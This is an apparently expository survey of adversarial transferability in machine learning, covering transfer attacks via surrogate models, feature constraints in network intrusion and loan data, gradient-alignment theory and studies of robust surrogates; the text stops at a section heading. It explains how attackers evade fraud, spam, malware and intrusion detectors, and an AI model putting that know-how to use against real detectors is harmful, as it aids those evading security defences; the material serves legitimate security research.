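# Adversarial transferability between models and the effect of restricting the feature space

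## Adversarial examples, transfer between models and limits on features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model misclassify it. The alteration can be tiny. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a fraud detector that lets a fraudulent payment through once its amount changes from 100 to 101 euros. Adversarial transferability is the tendency of an example crafted against one model to fool another, even one with a different design or training data. This matters for security because attackers seldom have a copy of the system they are targeting but can often train a similar one.

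NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, traces the subject back to work from 1988 and 2004, the latter on linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks, and images became the usual test bed. An attacker can slightly change every pixel of an image and still have an image. Other kinds of data allow fewer changes. A loan applicant cannot change her date of birth, and nobody can send a negative number of bytes. Such limits usually reduce the number of attacks that succeed. Whether they also make the remaining attacks transfer less well between models is a separate question, and answering it requires care about what is counted.

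### Surrogate model, target model and budget

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input with true label $y$. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $f(x') \neq y$ and $\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the $\ell_p$ norm. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

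Suppose an attacker changes a three-feature input from (0.20, 0.50, 0.70) to (0.23, 0.50, 0.66). The L0 measure is the number of features that changed, which is 2. The L2 measure is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. The L-infinity measure is the largest single change, 0.04. An L-infinity budget of 0.04 therefore allows this example, but an L0 budget of 1 rules it out, however small the two changes are.

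For images, the budget stands in for what a person would fail to notice, but this rationale is weaker for other kinds of data. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, prefer L0 for network data, because an attacker there may control only some of the features and no human looks at the result. However, a small L0 change can still alter what the input means. Switching an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" is a change of size 1, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, but it makes a different application, which the lender may be right to refuse.

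In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model. For example, an attacker with a spam filter's weights can find the word that lowers the spam score most and add it to a message. Attacks on neural networks usually use the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step based on this gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the allowed limit on changes to the input.

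In a transfer attack, the attacker does not know the target model's parameters, so she trains a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting examples to the target. The spammer in the example would train a filter on his own mail, find the helpful word there, and use it in mail to customers of a provider whose filter he has never inspected. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google this way. They sent 800 queries to the Amazon model, trained a logistic regression on the answers, and crafted examples against it. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of these examples, and the Google model, attacked the same way, misclassified 88.94%. Transfer attacks work partly because models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries.

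Transfer attacks are one kind of black-box attack, meaning an attack made without inside knowledge of the target. An attacker can also work without a surrogate, repeatedly adjusting an input based on the target's outputs. Those attacks raise different questions because they don't depend on transfer between models.

### Four restrictions on one connection record

Many models take a summary of an object as input, not the object itself. A network intrusion detector, for example, often works on a row of numbers and categories that summarizes the traffic. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, write this conversion as a mapping $\varphi: Z \to \mathcal{X}$. The problem space $Z$ is the set of real objects, such as programs or packets, and the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of vectors that the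 model takes as input.

A standard example of such a row comes from KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining contest. Researchers still attack its data and a later revision, NSL-KDD. FKIE-CAD's *KDD Cup 1999* page describes a connection record as a sequence of TCP packets between two addresses, with a definite start and end. Each record has 41 features and a label. The example below shows eight of the fields with invented values. Most of the field descriptions follow those that the University of California, Irvine (UCI) gave for the contest.

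| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| duration | 2 | length of the connection in seconds |
| protocol_type | tcp | transport protocol |
| service | telnet | network service at the destination |
| flag | normal | normal or error status |
| src_bytes | 230 | data bytes from source to destination |
| dst_bytes | 4,500 | data bytes from destination to source |
| logged_in | 1 | whether a login succeeded |
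| serror_rate | 0.00 | share of recent connections with a certain error |

Say the detector labels this record malicious, correctly, and the attacker wants the label "benign".

**Immutable features.** An attacker cannot change some fields, or cannot change them without ruining the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) treats protocol, service and flag in NSL-KDD as immutable because the traffic would stop functioning if they changed. Converting categories into yes-or-no columns expands the 41 features to about 120, but only 29 features are mutable, meaning that the attacker is able and allowed to change them. Sheatsley and colleagues also treat features that depend on the network itself, such as round-trip times, as immutable.

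**Ranges and types.** A mutable feature still has only certain legal values. Hugging Face's *NSL KDD* page shows three protocols, 70 services and 11 flags, rates between 0 and 1, and whole numbers for byte counts. An attack designed for pixels doesn't account for these limits. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) notes that FGSM puts non-binary values into binary features. In the record above, for example, it might change logged_in to 0.93. A feature's range can also depend on its starting value. The 2020 study lets src_bytes rise, because a sender can add empty packets, but not fall, because cutting real content might break the attack.

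**Rules that link features.** A record can have a legal value in every field and still be invalid. For example, Telnet runs over TCP, so a record can't combine the service "telnet" with the protocol_type "udp". Sheatsley and colleagues express such rules as implications: if one feature takes a given value, certain others must lie in given sets. Other rules are arithmetic. In the loan data that Simonetto and colleagues use, a formula gives the monthly instalment from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so none of the four can change alone. Attacks that ignore such rules often break them. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), which learned the rules from network and phishing data, found that up to 82% of the examples PGD produced violated them.

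**A real object must have the altered features.** An attacker might set duration to 1 second and src_bytes to 1.3 billion. Both values fall within the ranges that occur in NSL-KDD, and the protocol still fits the service. But to produce this record, she would have to send more than ten gigabits in one second, in packets that also carry out the intrusion. Every vector computed from real traffic satisfies the true rules of the domain, but the written list of rules is usually incomplete, so a vector can satisfy every rule on it without matching any traffic that could exist.

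Researchers differ in how many of these restrictions they impose. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) fixes the categorical fields, keeps every value non-negative, keeps packet and byte counts whole, and caps retransmitted bytes at total bytes. That leaves 23 of 29 features open to change, and the paper states that a record that passes these checks may still be impossible to send. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, changes standardized features without applying protocol rules, and therefore claims only a vulnerability in the model's input space. Both are reasonable things to measure. A "valid example" is defined as an altered input that satisfies every rule of its domain, but in practice experimenters treat an input as valid if it satisfies the rules they thought to check.

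### Three rates and their product

Suppose an attacker makes $N$ attempts, each starting from a different input. Of the crafted examples, $V$ are valid. Of those, $S$ fool the surrogate model, and of those in turn, $B$ fool the target model too. Then

- $v = V/N$ is the share of crafted examples that are valid;
- $s = S/V$ is the surrogate success rate, the share of valid examples that fool the surrogate;
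- $t = B/S$ is the conditional transfer rate, the share of valid, surrogate-fooling examples that also fool the target.

The end-to-end evasion rate is the share of all attempts that yield a valid example fooling both models, $B/N$. The intermediate counts cancel:

$$\frac{B}{N} = \frac{V}{N} \cdot \frac{S}{V} \cdot \frac{B}{S} = v \times s \times t.$$

This follows from the definitions and holds for any models, as long as $V$ and $S$ are above zero. If no valid example fools the surrogate, the evasion rate is zero and $t$ is undefined.

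The next table uses invented numbers to compare an attacker who may change anything with one who faces restrictions. Each attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

| Invented example | No restriction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid examples | 1,000 | 500 |
| Valid and fool the surrogate | 950 | 300 |
| Valid and fool both models | 665 | 210 |
| $v \times s \times t$ | 1 × 0.95 × 0.70 | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 |
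| End-to-end evasion rate | 66.5% | 21% |

Evasion falls by about two thirds, from 66.5% to 21%, while conditional transfer, $t$, is unchanged. The drop occurs because half the examples were invalid and the valid ones fooled the surrogate less often. Reporting only this drop as "transferability" would suggest that the two models now share fewer weaknesses, but there is no evidence for that in these numbers. Even if $t$ rose to 0.90, the restricted attacker's evasion rate would reach only 27%.

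Equal values of $t$ should also be compared with caution. The 0.70 on the left is based on 950 examples and the 0.70 on the right on only 300, which may have been made from the inputs that were easiest to attack. A fairer comparison of transfer would use only the inputs on which both attackers fooled the surrogate.

Whether a restriction lowers $v$ or $s$ depends on the attack as much as on the restriction. If an attack ignores the rules and its invalid results are discarded afterwards, the restriction lowers $v$. A constraint-aware attack follows the rules while it searches, so its $v$ can be 1 by design and any loss appears in $s$. Simonetto and colleagues tested several attacks on one neural network that separates botnet traffic from legitimate traffic. Plain PGD fooled the network on 100% of the inputs, but none of the results satisfied the domain's rules. When the researchers used a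 mathematical solver to repair the PGD results, all of them satisfied the rules but none fooled the network. Under the same rules, a genetic algorithm that optimized for misclassification, small changes and rule compliance together achieved all three for every input. A low $s$ under restriction can therefore mean either that few adversarial examples exist or that the algorithm was bad at finding them.

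Their loan data show why $s$ has to refer only to valid examples. A version of PGD with penalties for broken rules satisfied the rules on 61.68% of inputs and fooled the model on 22.03%, counting both valid and invalid examples. Multiplying these rates, as if the two outcomes were independent, gives about 13.6% of inputs with both, which overstates the measured 9.85%. The success rate among valid examples was therefore roughly 16%.

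### Different numbers under one name

Papers use the word "transferability" for several of these quantities. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" as the number of examples that fool both models divided by the number that fool the source model, which is $t$ when all examples are valid. Its glossary, a page earlier, defines the same term as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. Dyrmishi and colleagues use the conditional version.

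*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on ensembles, adds the condition that both models must classify the original input correctly. Without it, an input that the target already misclassified can count as a successful transfer. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that share few adversarial examples, defines transfer as the joint event that both models classify the original input correctly and the altered input incorrectly. According to the thesis, the probability of this joint event cannot isolate transfer, because it also depends on the two models' accuracy and the strength of the attack on the source model. That seems right if the question is how much two models have in common, but the joint probability is more useful to a defender who wants to know how many attacks will succeed.

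Papernot and colleagues count differently again. Their formula includes every crafted input that changes the target's output, whether or not it fooled the surrogate. To include such cases in the decomposition, take only the valid examples that fail to fool the surrogate, and let $u$ be the share of these that fool the target anyway. The target's total error on valid attacks, as a share of attempts, is then

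$$v \times [\,s \times t + (1 - s) \times u\,].$$

With a hypothetical $u$ of 0.10, the restricted attacker's rate above rises from 21% to 23% and the unrestricted attacker's from 66.5% to 67%. The two ways of counting differ more as $s$ falls, so the choice between them matters most in the restricted experiments. It mattered little where Papernot and colleagues compared models of the same type, because they tuned those attacks until the surrogate misclassified nearly every input.

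*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measures transferability by the change in the target classifiers' accuracy and in an attack severity score. Computing $t$ from either figure also requires knowing which examples fooled the surrogate.

### Being unable to change a feature and not knowing about it

An attacker may know exactly which features a detector uses but be unable to change half of them, or may be able to change all of them without knowing which ones the detector relies on. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the features an attacker knows, called "readable", from those she can modify, called "writable". *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) similarly separates knowledge of the feature set from whether an attacker can manipulate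 the traffic itself or the features directly.

Whether an attacker can change a feature does not depend on whether she knows the detector uses it. If she pads her packets, she raises src_bytes even if she does not know the detector has that field. But dst_bytes counts what the other machine sends back, so she may have little control over it even if the feature list is public.

The two handicaps also affect the attack differently. Ignorance makes the surrogate a poorer copy of the target, so an attack may succeed on the surrogate, with $s$ close to 1, and still fail on the target. It therefore mainly lowers $t$. Inability to change a feature limits the attack on any model, even one whose weights the attacker knows in full. According to Suciu and colleagues, the features she cannot change may cancel the effect of those she can. Deleting columns before training the surrogate tests ignorance.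 A test of inability must keep those columns in both models and leave their values unchanged during the attack.

A defender can also remove features from the target model itself, such as those that are easiest to manipulate. This changes both the model and the attacker's options. According to the 2021 review of intrusion detection, it also lowers detection performance when there is no attack.

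## Why an example made for one model fools another

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which drew attention to adversarial examples for neural networks, also reported that they transfer. Examples crafted on one network often fooled networks with different layers, and even networks trained on a separate part of the training images. This suggests that the errors were not just accidents of a single training run, since such accidents would not be expected to recur in a network trained on other images.

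Papernot and colleagues, who used transfer to attack Amazon's and Google's classifiers, also measured transfer between five kinds of model trained on handwritten digits: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. About 91% of the examples made on a logistic regression fooled an SVM, which also draws a boundary between classes but places it differently, while only about 6% fooled a neural network. About 23% of the examples made on the neural network fooled the logistic regression. An explanation of transfer has to account for both the high and the low rates, and for the different result when surrogate and target swap places.

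### The target's loss after a small step

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the effect of a transfer attack from the gradients of the two models. Write $g$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the input $x$, and $\hat g$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. The attacker knows only $\hat g$. With an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the step that raises the surrogate's loss fastest has length $\epsilon$ and points along $\hat g$:

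$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_2}.$$

If the step is small, or the target's loss is nearly linear around $x$, the target's loss rises by approximately the inner product of this step with the target's own gradient:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \hat\delta^{\top} g = \epsilon \times \lVert g\rVert_2 \times \frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_2\,\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

The last factor is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. So the rise equals the step length times the size of the target's gradient times the alignment. A white-box attacker would step along $g$, which gives an alignment of 1 and a rise of $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. Alignment is therefore the fraction of the white-box rise that a transfer attack achieves.

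Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the surrogate's gradient is (2, 0). With a budget of 0.1, the attacker moves the input by (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A white-box attacker would have raised it by 0.5. The formula also gives 0.3, as 0.1 × 5 × 0.6, because the cosine between the two gradients is 0.6. The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference, since the attacker uses only its direction.

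If the alignment is zero, the attack has no first-order effect on the target, and if it is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the correct label. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in the space of a 784-pixel digit image typically have a cosine of around 0.04 in absolute value, so an alignment of 0.2 between two models would be a strong sign that they had learned something in common.

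The formula also explains some of the asymmetry between models. The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the gradient size always comes from the target. The same argument holds for other norms with small changes. Under an L-infinity budget, for example, the attacker moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $\hat g$. The derivation leaves out limits on single features, and fixing some features changes both the gradient size and the cosine.

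An attack can raise the target's loss without causing a misclassification. Whether the target changes its answer also depends on how far the input was from its decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one label to another. The formula describes only the rise in loss, while the conditional transfer rate also depends on each input's distance from the boundary.

### How well the factors predict transfer

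Demontis and colleagues tested the target's gradient size and the alignment. They also tested a factor that is not in the formula, the variance of the surrogate's loss at an attacked point when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of the same kind of data. A flexible model often has a bumpy loss surface, and an attack on it can climb a nearby bump that exists only because of the particular training sample. The target was trained on other data, so its bumps are elsewhere. A simpler surrogate has a smoother surface, and its peaks are more likely to be peaks for the target too.

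For their main experiment, the researchers used images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the surrogate and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated everything on ten random splits. They trained six kinds of model, each in a simple and a complex version. In most cases the simple version had stronger regularization, a training penalty that discourages extreme weights.

Within each kind of model, gradient size predicted vulnerability well. The simple version always had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient size was not a reliable predictor across different kinds of model. The complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. This can happen because doubling all of a linear model's scores doubles its gradient without changing any of its decisions.

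Alignment, which can be compared across kinds of model, did better there. The researchers computed it on unaltered digits. It correlated with how similar the surrogate's perturbations were to those of a white-box attack on the target, and with the share of the white-box error that the transfer attack achieved. Both correlations were statistically significant. In practice, an attacker cannot compute alignment because it requires the target's gradient.

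As expected, attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose loss varied more. Attacks made on simple surrogates caused higher error rates on other models on average, and they worked almost as well when those surrogates were trained on only 20% of the surrogate data. An attacker may therefore need little data, if it is the right kind.

The main results also held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, up to 30 of them. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were much harder to fool on malware than on digits. The digit attack changed almost every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross a threshold somewhere in each tree. For example, one tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The malware attack changed only a few features, so it rarely affected enough trees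 to change the vote.

The comparisons of simple and complex models count how many of the ten repetitions went the predicted way, which shows that an effect is consistent but not that it is large. The tests also measure transfer by the target's total error on attacked inputs, not by the conditional transfer rate.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations for larger image networks. The researchers trained many surrogates in different ways and related each one's properties to its attack success against eight targets, four on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and four on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The correlation between gradient similarity, measured by the same cosine, and success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and the budget. For smoothness, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.77. A model is smooth if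 its loss has low curvature, so that the gradient changes little as the input moves. Together, gradient similarity and smoothness accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in success. The surrogate's accuracy and the rate at which the attack fooled the surrogate hardly correlated with success, though the researchers had deliberately kept both high.

On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more and similarity mattered less as the budget grew. This makes sense because the alignment at the starting point is a good guide to a short step, but the gradients can change direction along a longer path. On ImageNette, similarity's importance declined less, and for some targets it barely declined.

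In the same data, alignment seems useful for ranking surrogates but poor for predicting how many examples will transfer. The average alignment between a standard ResNet18 and a standard VGG16, two common image networks, was only 0.141 on CIFAR-10. That is about eight times what random directions would give, but the first-order formula suggests that a short transfer step would keep just 14% of the white-box gain. Yet a PGD attack on the ResNet18, with a budget of 8/255 for each pixel value, fooled the VGG16 about 71% of the time. The attack takes many steps, uses a different norm and has a fairly large budget, and 14% of a very large effect can still be enough to fool the second model.

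### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient gives the attacker one best direction, but many others may also work. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated how many by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that all fool the same model. If two models each have many such directions, they are more likely to share some.

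Their method again treats the loss as linear near the input. Suppose the loss must rise by $\gamma$ before the model misclassifies the input. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises it enough if its cosine with the gradient $g$ is at least $\alpha = \gamma / (\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2)$. The squared cosines between one vector and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So if $k$ such directions each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$, then $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. The largest possible $k$ is therefore $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough, up to 25 perpendicular directions will work. The researchers also show how to construct a set of the maximum size by rotating that many coordinate axes until they all make the same angle with the gradient. Since the true $\gamma$ is unknown, they tried several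 values and kept the one that produced the most misclassifications.

In an experiment with two small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of those also fooled the target. The figure of about 25 dimensions comes from this second number. Random perturbations from the space spanned by the directions found fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time, so the examples fill a region and are not isolated points.

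That figure is specific to that pair of networks. For two convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, the averages were 15.18 directions on the surrogate and 2.24 on the target, though random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time. The budget was also large, allowing all perturbations an L2 length of up to 5, whereas on the same digits a logistic regression's boundary was only about 4 away in the direction of a real digit from another class. A smaller budget would reduce the number of directions, in proportion to $\epsilon^2$ under the linear approximation.

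The same study also covers Android malware, using 1,000 yes-or-no features and changing at most ten at a time. The researchers sorted the most influential features into groups with no features in common, which automatically makes the perturbations perpendicular. They found an average of 42 successful groups per app, of which 22 transferred. Flipping ten random features did not raise the error rate. They did not check whether the altered apps would still work.

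The distances between models' decision boundaries help explain why so many adversarial directions carry over. Tramèr and colleagues moved in a straight line from each test input towards an adversarial example, the nearest real input of another class, and a random input that the model assigned to another class. They recorded where each model's answer changed. In all three directions, the boundaries of most pairs of models were closer to each other than either was to the input, so the similarity was not limited to adversarial directions.

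For two neural networks that classify digits, the surrogate's boundary lay an average of 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries averaged 0.32. An attacker therefore needs to move the input only slightly further to fool the target as well. When the target had been adversarially trained, meaning it had learned from adversarial examples with their correct labels, the gap grew to 0.63, for a total distance of 2.27, still well within the perturbation budget of 5. The researchers conclude that this defence had mainly made the gradients less useful to a white-box attacker and had barely moved the boundary. Their adversarially trained network dates from 2017, and the finding may not hold for models with stronger training.

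The distances also explain why attack strength matters. An example that stops just past the surrogate's boundary may not reach the target's, while one that uses its whole budget goes well past both. In the same study, an optimization method that stayed within the region where the surrogate is exactly linear fooled the surrogate on 93% of inputs, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% of those from a single full-length gradient step. Demontis and colleagues chose attacks that maximize the surrogate's error within the budget because these were already known to transfer better than attacks that make the smallest successful change. Two papers can therefore report very different transfer rates for the same pair of models because one attack stops earlier.

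### Features that models learn in common

The training data is one plausible reason that separately trained models show this alignment and have nearby boundaries. Without using any model, Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in a set of digit images, then moved each image along the difference between the two averages, away from its own class. The shifted digits remained readable, but the accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

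The direction between the averages helps tell 3s from 7s, so relying on it can improve a model's accuracy. The linear and quadratic models that did not rely on it had low accuracy. The paper proves more generally that some shifted inputs will fool a model if its internal features roughly preserve this direction and the model gives it enough weight. The convolutional network did not meet this condition, which is consistent with its better result.

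Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. People don't notice these patterns. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them, and networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same ones. On this account, an adversarial example transfers because it reverses a pattern that both models use.

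In their main experiment, they took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and added it to a new training set with that label. They did this for the whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. It classified well over half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. What a person sees in the training pictures has no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned from the small alterations. Since what it learned also worked on real pictures, the alterations must contain patterns also found in real pictures of cats.

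"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested the connection to transfer by training several architectures on a dataset built from one network's adversarial examples. The architectures that learned more from this dataset were also fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples. This is expected if transfer depends on a shared ability to pick up the same fragile patterns, although a comparison of a handful of architectures can't rule out other causes.

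Preetum Nakkiran raised the main objection the same year in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. He then relabelled these and trained a new network on them, but it learned nothing useful about real images. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to be accidents of one model. This result is consistent with the explanation that transfer comes from shared features. If anything, it supports the view that the examples that transfer exploit patterns in the data, while the others exploit quirks of the surrogate. But one cannot infer from an adversarial example alone that other models share the weakness.

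Two models can also be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing the same weakness, even when the patterns they use are real. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear and a quadratic classifier for 3s and 7s. On the normal digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two. The researchers then marked two central pixels in each image, giving them the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The product of the two pixels was now enough to identify the class. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model can't, and either pixel alone carries no information about the class.

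Both models remained easy to fool, but in different ways. The usual perturbations still fooled the linear model, and changing the sign of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither attack transferred, so an attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both models. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers leave open whether any natural dataset behaves this way. Still, the result shows that attacks need not transfer between two accurate but fragile models. It also suggests that low transfer between unlike models might mean they solve the same task in different ways.

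### Whether a robust surrogate is a better one

Demontis and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better from simple, stable surrogates, so an attacker might benefit from adversarially training her own surrogate. Adversarial training makes a model smoother because it penalizes sharp rises in loss close to training examples. The conclusions of three studies of this idea seem to conflict.

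Zhang and colleagues found that as they strengthened the surrogate's adversarial training, transfer first improved and then declined. They attribute this to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Light training makes the surrogate much smoother and reduces similarity only slightly. Heavier training adds little smoothness but keeps reducing similarity. They suggest that similarity falls because the surrogate learns from altered images, whose distribution differs from that of the target's training images.

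They tested that suggestion with other ways of altering the training data, including CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels. CutMix lowered similarity and made attacks from the surrogate transfer much less often. With a budget of 8/255, attacks from a standard surrogate fooled a DenseNet121 network 93.0% of the time, while attacks from a surrogate trained with heavy CutMix fooled it only 22.6% of the time. This supports the idea that changing the training data harms transfer, but it is still a hypothesis that it does so in the same way as adversarial training.

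The results also show that the smoothest surrogate is not always the best choice. The researchers compared a penalty on the size of the input gradient, which produces very smooth models, with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to find weights where small changes do little harm. Sharpness-aware minimization gave less smooth surrogates but better alignment. It did better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 but worse in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. Combining it with a penalty on the inputs usually beat either method alone. Against the VGG16 on CIFAR-10, one such combination raised the attack success rate from about 71% to 97% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

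Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reported that adversarial training made surrogates more effective against every type of target. They adversarially trained 36 image architectures on ImageNet, took standard versions of the same architectures, and tested eight surrogates on sixteen larger targets. They warned that if many developers defend their models this way, attackers may gain better surrogates.

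In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks with 181 models, taking the defended ones from the public collection RobustBench. They found that a defended surrogate worked better than an undefended one against defended targets, but much worse against undefended targets. It did not seem to matter how robust the defended surrogate was.

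The designs differ in several ways that could affect the outcome.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| Surrogates | one architecture per dataset, trained in many ways | four small architectures, with and without adversarial training | published models, defended and undefended |
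| Strength of defence | varied step by step | light (2/255) | as published, from weak to strong |
| Attack budget | 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |
| Targets | mostly undefended | both | both |

Two of the studies used ImageNet and measured errors over all attacked images, so their averages can be compared. The figures below are the target models' error rates. For Awad and colleagues, they are 100% minus the reported accuracy. For Fenaux and colleagues, the defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

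| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate, undefended target | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| Defended surrogate, undefended target | 73.4% | 32.4% |
| Undefended surrogate, defended target | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate, defended target | 86.8% | 32.6% |

Both studies found that a defended surrogate works better against a defended target. Zhang and colleagues found the same when they attacked an adversarially trained VGG16. A standard surrogate fooled it 22.5% of the time, while a surrogate with the same training fooled it 69.6% of the time. The ImageNet error rates in the right-hand column include the 28.3% of images that defended targets misclassified without any attack. The attacks added 1.7 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and 4.2 with a defended one, so the defended surrogate more than doubled the added error.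 Benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates will therefore make defended models look safer than they are.

The real conflict is over undefended targets, where the defended surrogate helped slightly in one study and did much worse in the other. The strength of the defence probably explains much of this difference. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of only 2/255, then attacked with a budget eight times as large. Zhang and colleagues would class these as slightly robust surrogates and a large attack budget, the conditions in which smoothness should help most. On ImageNette, adversarial training of the surrogate raised the success rate against a standard VGG16 only from 11.2% to 14.7% at a budget of 4/255, but from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255. Fenaux and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and chose models that had been developed to be as robust as possible.

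One of their attacks is consistent with this interpretation. It trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before using it, which the researchers believe may undo some of the defence. With the most robust surrogate on CIFAR-10, this attack produced an average error of 95.5% on undefended targets, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%.

The claim that the surrogate's robustness does not matter has weaker support. To test it, Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten to attack the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction would arise about one time in seven if there were no relation, so the data neither establish a relation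 nor rule out a fairly strong one. The ten models also differed in architecture and training method, which could hide an effect of robustness. Finally, a correlation coefficient measures a straight-line trend, so it can be near zero when transfer rises and then falls. Transfer followed that pattern when Zhang and colleagues varied the training of a single architecture.

The warning from Awad and colleagues also needs qualification. Their defended models misclassified between 28% and 50% of ordinary images, and these errors count towards the 86.8%. The models were also tested far outside the range they were trained for. A white-box PGD attack with a budget of 5/255 already reduced their accuracy to between 3% and 13%. The researchers think attacks transfer well between such models because the models all respond to the same meaningful parts of an object, such as the head and legs of an ostrich,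 whereas a standard model responds to texture. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced a few networks. The explanation is reasonable, but it differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the shared features are the ones people don't see.

Neither ImageNet comparison isolates the conditional transfer rate, because both count every attacked image, including those where the attack failed on the surrogate. Such failures are common when the surrogate is strongly defended, since it resists many white-box attacks. They may explain some of the low success rate against undefended targets, but the published averages are not enough to determine how much.

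## What a limit on features does to an attack's strength and to its transfer

To first order, a transfer attack increases the target's loss by the product of the step length, the size of the target's gradient, and the alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients. Fixing some features can change both the gradient size and the alignment. If it only shortens the gradients, attacks on every model become weaker, and a larger perturbation budget compensates. If it also turns the surrogate's gradient away from the target's, the attack weakens more on the target than on the surrogate.

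The effects of a feature limit on an attack's strength and transfer can be calculated exactly for linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. The gradient of such a model points along the same line at every input. Most of what follows is derived for linear models, and it applies to a neural network only to the extent that the network is nearly linear around the input.

### The gradient over the mutable features

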